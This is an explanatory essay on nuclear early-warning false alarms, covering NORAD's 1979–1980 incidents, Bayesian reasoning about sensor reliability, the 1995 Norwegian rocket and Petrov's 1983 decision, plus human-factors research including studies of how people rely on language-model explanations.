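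Divided management was the other reason. Eight contractors worked under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The commander asked three times, without success, for the programme's managers to move to Colorado, where the computers were.

GAO traced the false alarms to mistakes in operating procedure and to software that didn't sufficiently check outgoing messages, not to either of these. But there was probably an indirect connection. The longer the system remained unfinished, the longer NORAD had to test on it, and programmers who were busy adapting unsuitable machines had less time to write checks. Lack of computing power also forced NORAD to track most of the roughly 4,000 objects in orbit by less accurate methods than it had planned. Whether better tracking would have identified the falling rocket of October 1979 is unknown.

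Hart and Goldwater objected instead that the government bought missile warning computers under the same slow rules as payroll computers, so that the equipment was out of date before anyone used it. Jack Brooks, the congressman who then asked GAO to investigate, took them to mean that the rules had caused the false alarms. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the alarms or delayed the system. But the senators had complained of delay and obsolescence, and had not said that the rules caused the alarms. Brooks was also not neutral, since the law behind the rules was known as the Brooks Act.

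Four years later Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the situation was much the same. He attributed the earlier alarms to a 46-cent chip and "lax test procedures", a firmer conclusion about November 1979 than Hartinger's investigators could reach. He also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In 1979, by contrast, Brown had told Carter that the episode was, overall, a considerable reassurance.

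Bowsher reported that even when no equipment failed, the same sensor readings could lead to different assessments, because the computers at NORAD and those at the other three command posts processed data differently. The Air Force had known about the differences since 1980 and had removed about half of them. Cheyenne Mountain also did not yet have an uninterruptible power supply, so a power cut could shut the computers down for five or six minutes, about as much warning as an attack from submarines would have allowed.

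The Joint Chiefs had released NORAD from having to use the standard computers in August 1981, but NORAD was still using them in 1985. The Pentagon had promised replacements by 1987 but now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. Bowsher testified that false events "have not stopped".

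## How likely is it that an alarm is true?

If attacks are rare enough, even an excellent sensor will give mostly false alarms. How much an operator should believe an alarm depends on three numbers: the probability of an attack before the alarm sounded (the base rate, p), the probability that the sensor reports a real attack (h), and the probability that it reports an attack when there is none (f). Bayes' rule combines them to give the probability that the alarm is true.

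An alarm can come about in two ways. Either there is an attack and the sensor detects it, which has the probability h × p, or there is no attack and the sensor raises a false alarm, which has the probability f × (1 − p). The probability that an alarm is true is the share of true alarms among all alarms:

P(attack given alarm) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a sensor detects 99 attacks in 100 (h = 0.99) and raises one false alarm a year (f = 1/365 per night). If the chance of an attack on a quiet night is one in a million, a million such nights would bring, on average, one attack and 2,740 false alarms, so about one alarm in 2,800 would be true. If the chance rises to 1 in 1,000 per night in a severe crisis, a thousand such nights would bring one attack and two or three false alarms, so about 27% of the same sensor's alarms would be true.

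The same rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by h/f, which is about 361 here, so odds of one to a million become 361 to a million.

One false alarm a year is close to the historical rate if only serious ones count. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which include six Threat Assessment Conferences. Other ways of counting give very different values of f. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Brzezinski told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, or fewer than one every two years. But if every conference call about a possible threat counts as an alarm, there were 149 in 1980 alone. At that rate, an alarm in the crisis example would be true only about 0.24% of the time.

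### Adding a second sensor

Now suppose a second sensor also detects 99 attacks in 100. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm in 1 case in 1,000, whatever the first sensor has reported. If both report an attack, the odds that the attack is real go up by a further factor of 990. The alarm is then true about 26% of the time on a quiet night and 99.7% of the time in a crisis. This increase is the statistical argument for dual phenomenology.

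The result depends on the two sensors making their errors independently. Suppose both send data through one faulty computer, which makes the second sensor repeat the first sensor's false alarms half the time. The second report then only doubles the odds that the alarm is true, because it would accompany nearly every true alarm but also half the false ones.

| Sensors | Alarm true on a quiet night | Alarm true in a crisis |
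|---|---|---|
| One | 0.04% | 27% |
| Two, independent | 26% | 99.7% |
| Two, with a shared cause of error | 0.07% | 42% |

Adding more sensors behind the same computer would hardly help. Half of all false alarms would still appear on every sensor, so even with a hundred sensors, the chance that an alarm is true in a crisis would be about 42%. Independence matters more than the number of sensors. When attacks are rare, even a small shared cause of error makes alarms much less reliable. If the second sensor repeats only one in a hundred of the first sensor's errors, the chance that an alarm is true falls from 26% to about 3% on a quiet night, though it stays at 97% in a crisis.

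Sensors that use the same physics can still be partly independent. Geoffrey Forden, who wrote the PBS account of Cold War false alarms, reports that after sunlight triggered a false alarm from its satellites in 1983, the Soviet Union apparently launched more satellites into a different orbit just to get a second angle on the American missile fields. Sunlight reflected off clouds towards one satellite would then miss the other.

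### When the other sensors report nothing

A working sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. When the PARCS radar raised an alarm in June 1978, for example, the Threat Assessment Conference lasted seven minutes, and Odom thought an attack very unlikely because the radar came so late in the warning sequence.

Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose an earlier sensor detects 99 attacks in 100 and rarely gives a false alarm. Its silence then divides the odds of an attack by about a hundred. In the crisis example, that would reduce the probability of an attack after an alarm from 27% to about 0.4%. Satellites and other radars came before PARCS in the sequence, and the silence of several independent sensors would reduce the probability much further.

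This reasoning works only if the silent sensors are working. An enemy might begin an attack by disabling them, and Bruce Blair found that NORAD therefore treated an unexplained outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. That makes sense only if such outages are much more common during attacks than in crises without one, and nobody has data on outages during attacks.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning what analysts believed about the enemy's intentions. Positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, the intelligence could already be positive, so a single false alarm from the satellites or radars would be enough to justify that assessment.

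Blair thought this dangerous, and the arithmetic supports his view. Strategic intelligence is information about the base rate, which has to be very high before an alarm from one sensor is convincing. An alarm from the single sensor in the example would be 90% likely to be true only if the chance of an attack that night were already about 1 in 40. A rule that counts two positive signs out of three can't distinguish that situation from a much milder crisis.

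A crisis can also increase the number of false alarms. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, retells an episode from 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received four reports in one night:

- unidentified jets over Turkey, which were a flock of swans
- a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, which were an escort for the Syrian president
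- a British bomber shot down over Syria, which had in fact had mechanical trouble
- a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles, which was on a scheduled exercise.

General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the combination of four reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Four such reports are weaker confirmation than they seem, because tension makes all of them more likely. More ships and aircraft are moving, and more people are watching for them. If a crisis raises the false-alarm rate in the example tenfold, the chance that an alarm is true falls from 27% to about 3.5%.

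### The threshold for an alarm

Engineers can change h and f without changing the sensor by adjusting the threshold, which is how closely a reading must resemble a missile launch before the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases both h and f.

The next table illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which readings on ordinary nights and readings during attacks follow separate bell curves of equal width. The curves are spaced so that the middle threshold gives the figures for the single sensor above.

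| Threshold | False alarms | Attacks missed | Alarm true on a quiet night | Alarm true in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 4% |
| Middle | 1 a year | 1 in 100 | 0.04% | 27% |
| High | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 20 | 0.35% | 78% |

Marsh describes the same trade-off for the decision to retaliate, and writes that nobody can make one type of error less likely without making the other more likely. This is true for a given sensor and set of data, but a better sensor, or time to check again, can make both errors less likely.

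The right threshold depends on what the alarm sets in motion. If a commander considers losing the bombers on the ground 10,000 times as bad as starting their engines on a false alarm, the crews should start the engines whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 10,000. Even on a quiet night, when an alarm is true once in 2,800 times, the chance is well above that threshold. Strategic Air Command's instruction to start engines on any indication of attack is therefore defensible, as long as nobody on the other side mistakes the engine starts for preparations to strike.

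For launching missiles, by contrast, acting needlessly is the worse error. A needless launch starts a nuclear war, while waiting risks losing part of the force that would retaliate. A leader who considers a needless launch 99 times as bad as a failure to launch in time should launch only if the probability of a real attack is at least 99%. In the examples above, the probability reaches that level only when two independent sensors report an attack during a crisis. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) proposed a way to calculate the risks of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond under four policies, ranging from launch on warning to launch only after impact.

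Timing matters as well as probability. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a Bayesian model for intelligence analysts, with Pearl Harbor as the test case. The model requires a warning to come early enough for the response plans to work. An analyst may therefore have to warn at a lower probability than she would like, because the warning would come too late if she waited to be more certain.

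### What happens if false alarms become rarer?

Suppose engineers cut false alarms to one every ten years without missing any more attacks. An alarm would then be true about 0.4% of the time on a quiet night and 78% of the time in a crisis.

This is an improvement, but it makes the remaining false alarms more dangerous. The operator can't tell a false alarm from a true one when it sounds, so in a crisis both would seem 78% likely to be true. With one false alarm a year, an alarm in the crisis would be only 27% likely to be true, so a leader who would launch if an attack seemed more likely than not would wait, and there would be no risk of a false alarm starting a war. With one false alarm in ten years, the same leader would launch on any alarm, and the risk of a false alarm starting a war would be about 0.8% over a 30-night crisis.

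Other leaders would benefit from the change. If a leader would launch on any alarm during a crisis, the risk over 30 nights falls from about 8% to 0.8%. If a leader requires 99% certainty that an attack is real, an alarm from one sensor isn't enough either before or after the change. Rarer false alarms also make it easier to recognise a real attack, and they give crews less reason to stop trusting the system. Whether the improvement reduces the risk of accidental war therefore depends on the leader's threshold, which engineers probably don't know.

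### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to calculate how often false alarms would lead to war. Their results differ enormously, mainly because they disagree about independence and how people would behave.

Marsh calculated how often false alarms from two different kinds of sensor would overlap. She assumed that false alarms came at random, once a year on average, and that a launch order took three minutes to carry out. For missiles with a flight time of 30 minutes, the two alarms would have to begin within 27 minutes of each other. Dividing 27 minutes by the number of minutes in a year gives a chance of 1 in 19,467, so she expected this overlap less than once in 19,467 years. If the United States launched on the report of one kind of sensor alone, a false alarm could lead to a launch in as little as a year.

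Marsh's large number holds only if the two kinds of sensor give false alarms independently of each other. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both kinds, there would be a double false alarm about once a century. In November 1979, test data reached several command posts at once, which shows that shared causes exist.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to conclude that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack had about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, because missiles with short flight times left almost no time to check a warning.

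Wallace explained some of the reasoning in an interview with Banner (1986), in *Untrustworthy PALS*. He counted hundreds of false alarms a year, about one of them extremely serious, and noted that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had kept forces on alert for 30 days. But at one serious alarm a year, the chance of having one within 30 days is only 8%, or 15% if two countries each have one a year. Most of the 50% must therefore come from lesser alarms that crews normally dismiss but might not resolve in time.

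Marsh had already criticised that step in an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which counted every Missile Display Conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation followed automatically if nobody resolved it before the deadline. Marsh attributed the rise in conferences, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The 50% is also the chance of a dangerous alarm, which equals the chance of war only if no officer or leader would hold back. Wallace came close to assuming this when he told Banner that a person with only a minute to decide performs no better than a computer.

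Barrett and colleagues treated human restraint as an unknown. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of which events must combine to cause a failure, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they considered credible. A war in their model requires a false alarm, a decision to treat it as serious enough for a Missile Attack Conference, and a decision to launch. Their main assumptions were:

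- False alarms occur as often as they did in the United States between 1977 and 1983.
- The Russian system works like the American one.
- The chance of a crisis between the two countries is between 0 and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
- In a crisis, one unresolved alarm from a single kind of sensor may be enough for a Missile Attack Conference.

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was a 0.9% chance of inadvertent war per year, and their mean was 2%. Ninety percent of their results were between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the 90% range became 0.001% to 5%.

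The model's most important input, the probability that a leader would launch nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm, has almost no evidence behind it. In the only known case where a leader explicitly considered doing so, a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile to Russian radar crews in 1995, and Boris Yeltsin didn't launch. The model's probability of launching outside a crisis is based on this single case and averages one in three. There were no cases during a crisis, so the model gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1, which averages one in two. If these averages are too high, the final estimate will be too high as well.

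The timing is also partly guesswork. Barrett and colleagues assume that crews resolve an alarm in about 3.5 minutes on average, and that the chance it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5), which is 0.3% after 20 minutes but 42% after three. They acknowledge that they based the formula on mathematical reasoning, not data.

They also found that reducing false alarms lowered the risk by less than one would expect, though for a different reason than in the example of the leader's threshold. Their model estimates how often officers would escalate a false alarm from the number they have already declined to escalate. If there have been fewer false alarms, the researchers have less evidence of restraint, so their estimate rises even though the officers have not changed.

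### Nobody can measure the base rate

None of these models of accidental war contains p, the probability of a real attack. They use substitutes for it, such as how often crises occur and how likely leaders are to believe an alarm, but a leader's belief should depend on p.

The historical record limits p only loosely. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war are statistically compatible with any annual risk up to 8%. The United States has gone about 28,000 nights without a nuclear attack since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. If every night carried the same risk, the same method gives an upper limit on p of about 1 in 10,000. At that limit, an alarm from the single sensor would be true 3.5% of the time, about a hundred times as often as with a p of one in a million.

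Estimates of the overall risk of nuclear war don't show how likely an alarm is to be true. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes' rule to estimate the expected probability of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, or roughly 1% a year. His figure includes wars that grow out of a crisis or a conventional conflict, so it can't be compared directly with the false-alarm models. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes such assessments as largely intuitive and notes that they range from zero to certainty.

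The value of p is most uncertain during severe crises, when it matters most. The Cuban missile crisis is the only clear example of a severe nuclear crisis between the superpowers, and 30 nights without an attack are compatible with any p up to almost 1 in 10. If p were that high, a single sensor's alarm would be true 97% of the time. If p were 1 in 1,000, as in the example, the alarm would be true 27% of the time. An operator cannot tell from the record which value of p is right.

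## Why do operators misunderstand what they are shown?

An operator who doesn't know how likely an attack was before the warning has to rely on the screen, and she can misunderstand it in three ways. She can mistake what a symbol stands for, for example by reading a 6 as six missiles when it means six radar contacts. She can misunderstand how the machine produced the output, which she needs to know to judge how far to trust it. She can also misunderstand what the detected event means. For example, a missile that is real and correctly tracked may be heading for a test range.

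A clearer display helps operators read the symbols, and training on the machine helps them understand how it produces its output. Neither helps them much in working out what an event means, because that depends on the other side's plans, which the machine doesn't show.

### A line test in the format of an attack

NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the three other American command posts and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa to check that the lines were working. Hart and Goldwater found that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

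A small computer called a multiplexer put the messages together. In May 1980 a chip in it began to replace some zeros with 2s. The wrong digits appeared at random, in different parts of the message and at different command posts. A 000 could become 002 or 200, which the receiving display showed as a count of missiles. The Pentagon later blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip, according to the National Security Archive.

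The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. Brown wrote in his Department of Defense memorandum to Carter that nobody took any alert action because the numbers vanished so quickly. NORAD began to look for the fault.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, points out in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that a chip producing stray 2s can't explain the 9,000, or a count of 6 that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD couldn't make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. The chip is still the best explanation, because all the other recorded counts consist of 2s and zeros.

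### Thirty-two minutes on 3 June

Podvig reconstructed the alarm of 3 June from the declassified documents. Most of the times below come from Captain Victor Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a chronology by NORAD's operations staff, and the rest from Brown's memorandum. The accounts sometimes differ by about a minute.

| Washington time | On the displays | What people did |
|---|---|---|
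| 02:21 | Pentagon: missiles marked as no threat, for a few seconds | Nothing |
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 02:27 | | Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 to 02:29 | Strategic Air Command: display cleared | NORAD reported all clear, and the crews probably shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
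| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 02:49 | | The duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
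| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally stated that there was no attack |
| 02:57 | | The conference ended, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later |

Some of these numbers were impossible. The Soviet Union had declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles in the arms talks of 1979, so it couldn't have fired 2,020 missiles at once. When the Pentagon's display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed, the officers looking at it were on the telephone to three other command posts, where no one had noticed an explosion.

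NORAD gave the same answer four times, first on the telephone at the start and then at 02:28, 02:40 and 02:54. Only Hart and Goldwater mention the first telephone call. The chronology lists the other three answers. Podvig can't see how the last answer differed from the earlier ones, except that it was formal.

During the alarm, the crew of the president's airborne command post at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington taxied into position for take-off. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski forwarded. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had assessed the information as false, and stayed in the air for several hours.

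At 02:53 the commander of American forces in the Atlantic added to the false reports by reporting signs of submarine-launched missiles. *3/6 June False Indications* lists this as a mistake but doesn't explain it. Anyone who joined the call late could have taken the report as confirmation from a separate source.

### Why didn't disbelief end the alarm?

Hart and Goldwater's interviews suggest that nobody believed in the attack for long. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the posts' displays did not match.

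All three reasons depend on knowing what an attack looks like, and none explains where the numbers came from. The officers could tell that the display was wrong, but not what was wrong with it or whether the same fault affected anything else they relied on. When Carter asked what had triggered the display, Brzezinski replied in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that nobody could say yet, and that the "mysteries" of the incident had disturbed the Defense Department enough that it had begun reviewing the whole system.

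An enemy could also plant senseless data. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the crews decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data fed into the system. Podvig replies that this worry can distort judgement. An operator who has learned to suspect a trick will hesitate to dismiss numbers just because they are absurd.

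The officers in Nebraska had another reason for doubt at 02:31, because the warning of 2,020 missiles supposedly came from the northern radars, which didn't report to them directly. But they did have direct data from the satellites, which would have detected two thousand burning rockets. The missing radar data might explain a few minutes of hesitation, but hardly half an hour.

Procedure explains more of the delay. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer at the Pentagon called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. He apparently saw no way to end the alarm except by raising it to a level at which aircraft took off.

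The commands may also have understood the rules differently. The Pentagon sent them a written clarification on 12 June. A memorandum to Brown of 14 June, declassified only in 2025, describes a conference call held on 13 June to make sure that all the commands involved understood what to do when the system indicated missiles.

### What the crews had learned by 6 June

To reproduce the fault, NORAD returned its computers to their 3 June configuration. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Seconds later, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. NORAD had installed a program to catch the error, but it didn't work.

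The Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference within two minutes. About 90 seconds later, NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false display. More false missiles appeared over the next ten minutes, but the duty officers didn't escalate. That day, Odom wrote to Brzezinski from the White House that the information was almost identical to that of 3 June.

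Strategic Air Command's officers had known about the fault for three days, but they started the engines again because the standing instruction still required it. The command took 17 minutes to end its alert. Knowing about the fault seems to have shortened the conference, although a telephone line that the posts had kept open since 3 June must also have helped.

Hart and Goldwater wrote of both days that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had caught the machine's error before anyone did anything that couldn't be undone. They called the engine starts prudent. Podvig thinks their account of the Threat Assessment Conference is far too generous. He sees no reason for even a Missile Display Conference on either day, and he thinks someone should have questioned the engine starts on 6 June. Scott Sagan adds that the same false alarm could have had worse consequences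 during a crisis, or if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

Podvig expects too much of the lowest level of conference, which crews held about a dozen times a day to sort out ambiguous data. His criticism of the Threat Assessment Conference is more convincing, because on 6 June the same officers managed without one. Podvig wanted to know why people who disbelieved a display went on acting on it. The senators were mostly answering a different question, though they were right that the country had not come close to launching missiles.

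### When the missile is real

On the evening of 14 March 1980, satellites detected Soviet missiles taking off near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom wrote the next day that launches from there were not unusual. But this time, one missile's threat fan, the area where it might land, covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Early in its flight, a missile is still accelerating, and a small difference in when its motor stops makes a large difference to where it lands. The fan of possible landing points on the display is therefore wide at first and narrows as the sensors gather more data. A fan that reaches Oregon means only that the data can't yet rule out a landing there, so anyone who reads it as a forecast misunderstands both the symbol and what is happening.

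The crews interpreted the missile launch correctly. Within five minutes they had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought they might have been able to avoid a Threat Assessment Conference, but after listening to the call he considered it prudent. The records still conflict on the number of missiles. Odom counted two, while Hart and Goldwater counted four and identified them as submarine-launched missiles fired for troop training.

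The Russian case of 25 January 1995 was harder for the operators. Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its first stage came from a retired American tactical missile. The policy institute Chatham House reports that the rocket was much larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets and resembled a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, on radar. The crew of the early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, reported the rocket.

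Norway had written to Russia and other neighbours on 21 December. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where the rocket's parts would fall and a launch window of almost four weeks, as the timing depended on the weather. It never reached the radar crew. The Russian foreign ministry may have failed to pass it on, or it may have been lost in the post.

The radar was working, and the crew probably understood it. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, says the crew reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, which was accurate. A general on duty then decided to alert the highest levels. He may have feared that a single missile could explode high above Russia and disable its radars with an electromagnetic pulse. A lone missile is usually a reason to doubt an attack, since a nuclear war is unlikely to start with just one, but Russian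 planners regarded it as a possible opening move. More training on the radar would have done little to help the crew. They needed the letter, or a few more minutes to see that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

### How dangerous was the Norwegian rocket?

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts of the incident, which differ widely on how dangerous it was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, wrote that Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to launch, and that his officers had probably told him he must. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger.

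Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to his commanders, for the first time. Two days after the launch, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* observed that this was convenient, because the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's reputation as a military power. The warning forces also had a motive to make the alarm seem important. They were resisting a plan to put them under the command of the missile forces, and the alarm gave them a chance to prove their usefulness.

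Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm had probably reached the warning forces' command centre but not Yeltsin. He found it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase the next day. He said Russia would not launch in response to one missile and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gave an account that falls between these two. He said the alert automatically rose as far as the briefcase, then dropped within minutes, and reportedly never reached the crews who would have launched the missiles.

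No official record settles the matter. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, written ten years after the event, notes that Russia had never disclosed the details and that its military insisted the system had stopped the alarm as it should. Podvig's version seems most likely, because he explains both what the system would do with a single missile and why people would exaggerate. But he relies on private conversations and on his knowledge of how the system normally works, which is weaker evidence than a log from that morning.

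The dispute also affects estimates of accidental nuclear war. If Yeltsin never had to decide, Barrett and colleagues had no case on which to base their probability of a launch outside a crisis.

### Mental models, modes and checklists

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, a mental model is a person's idea of how a machine turns inputs into outputs. People use it to predict what the machine will do and to explain surprises. A wrong model can go unnoticed for years because its predictions are right as long as the machine works normally.

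Officers at Strategic Air Command could naturally assume that a number appeared on their display when NORAD had counted missiles. This was accurate enough until May 1980, but it left out the constant line tests, which sent messages containing zeros, and the separate device that filled in the message after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis. An officer who knew about these could have guessed on 3 June that something had corrupted the message after the analysis, and could have checked by asking what NORAD's own screen showed.

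Mode confusion is a common way for a mental model to fail. Many machines have several modes in which the same symbol means different things, and users can lose track of which mode is active. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg descended much too fast and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the same digits, displayed as 33, meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

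NORAD's messages had a similar weakness. Line tests and attack warnings used the same format, and only zeros in the missile counts marked a message as a test. NORAD later gave line tests a format without missile counts, so a wrong digit in a test could no longer look like a report of missiles.

Checklists are meant to help people who have no time to work things out, but whoever writes them has to foresee the situation. Hart and Goldwater doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario, and asked whether training gave the controllers the right balance between following the list and using their judgement. Podvig suggests that an option such as "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. The crews had no such option and evidently did not feel free to invent one.

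An entry like that would have to tell the operator what to do next. If it let her ignore the whole system, an enemy could send nonsense data before launching missiles. A safer entry would tell her to set aside the suspect display and rely on the direct sensor readings. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command did something similar by telling its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data in most circumstances before alerting the bombers.

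### Do explanations and confidence figures help?

Newer systems can display reasons for their output or a confidence level. Experiments on whether this helps operators judge the output have had mixed results.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of an AI system. Explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, because a fluent explanation made an answer more persuasive without helping people check it. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided links to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, since both gave them something to check the answer against.

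In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read a language model's answers and estimate how likely each was to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. The researchers then reworded the explanations to express as much doubt as the model's internal probabilities implied. Participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

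That improvement depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The better people understood a poorly calibrated figure, the more it would mislead them. Nobody can check the calibration of an attack warning system against real attacks, because there have been none.

Participants in both experiments answered quiz-like questions, with no emergency and no chain of command, so the effects may not be the same size in a warning crew. But explanatory data didn't protect the nurses in the Ohio State experiment either, and their task was closer to an operator's. The benefit of sources is the most relevant result for attack warning, since the direct sensor lines of 1980 similarly let an officer see the evidence behind NORAD's summary.

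A confidence figure is also more useful to someone who knows how the machine calculates it. Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre in September 1983 when the system reported American missiles and gave the report its highest level of reliability. He had spent several weeks debugging the system's main computer. According to Chatham House, he first became suspicious because of the rating, which the system should not have been technically able to give under the conditions that night.

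## Do people overrule a machine that is wrong?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow, and Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether the alarm was real. The bunker controlled the Oko satellites, which monitored American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system just that year, hoping to extend the warning to about 30 minutes.

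The computer reported one missile, then four more. It was a tense month. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, controllers had mistaken it for an American surveillance plane.

### How sunlight could look like missiles

Forden and his co-authors worked out what the satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, could see at that moment. It was almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, near the highest point of its orbit, and the American missile fields lay at the very edge of the visible Earth. The system's designers had chosen this slanting view because the long path through the air absorbed much of the infrared in sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds.

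This design is vulnerable to high clouds because there is little air above them. Clouds usually do no harm because they scatter sunlight in all directions. But near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight at the satellite, as a lake does to someone looking across it towards a low sun. When the siren sounded, a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. The count probably rose as one cloud after another began to reflect the light.

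This account is a reconstruction that assumes there were high clouds over Montana that day. The Soviets' apparent remedy was to view the missile fields from a second angle, which supports the reconstruction.

According to Chatham House, Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites, and they matched the first warning. This fits badly with a mirror-like reflection as the cause, because such a reflection goes mainly in one direction and shouldn't have reached a satellite elsewhere. Perhaps he was looking at more readings from the same satellite, or perhaps the account is wrong.

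### Petrov's reasons for doubt

In an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov said his team was close to panic that night. He said he had no time to think about whether he would start a world war, because he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He told his commander that the system was giving false information. Forden and colleagues write instead that he "took no action", which may only mean that he didn't confirm the attack.

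He gave several reasons over the years, and some were better than others:

- **There were too few missiles.** Petrov had learned to expect a massive attack, and nobody, he thought, would start a war with five missiles.
- **The reliability rating was too high** for the conditions that night.
- **The system was new and unreliable.** Chatham House reports that 12 Oko satellites had already failed.
- **The radars showed nothing.** Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists this among the things that supported his view.

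In the first minutes, the fact that the radars had detected nothing was very weak evidence against an attack, because they couldn't yet have detected real missiles. If they had still detected nothing a quarter of an hour later, that would have been nearly conclusive.

The number of missiles was much better evidence. Suppose that one in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five would then divide the odds of an attack by 50. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, this would lower the probability that an alarm from one sensor was true from 27% to about 0.7%.

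The assumption about how an attack would begin is weak, because a country trying to kill the other side's leaders or blind its radars might fire only a few missiles first. Russian planners still took this possibility seriously in 1995.

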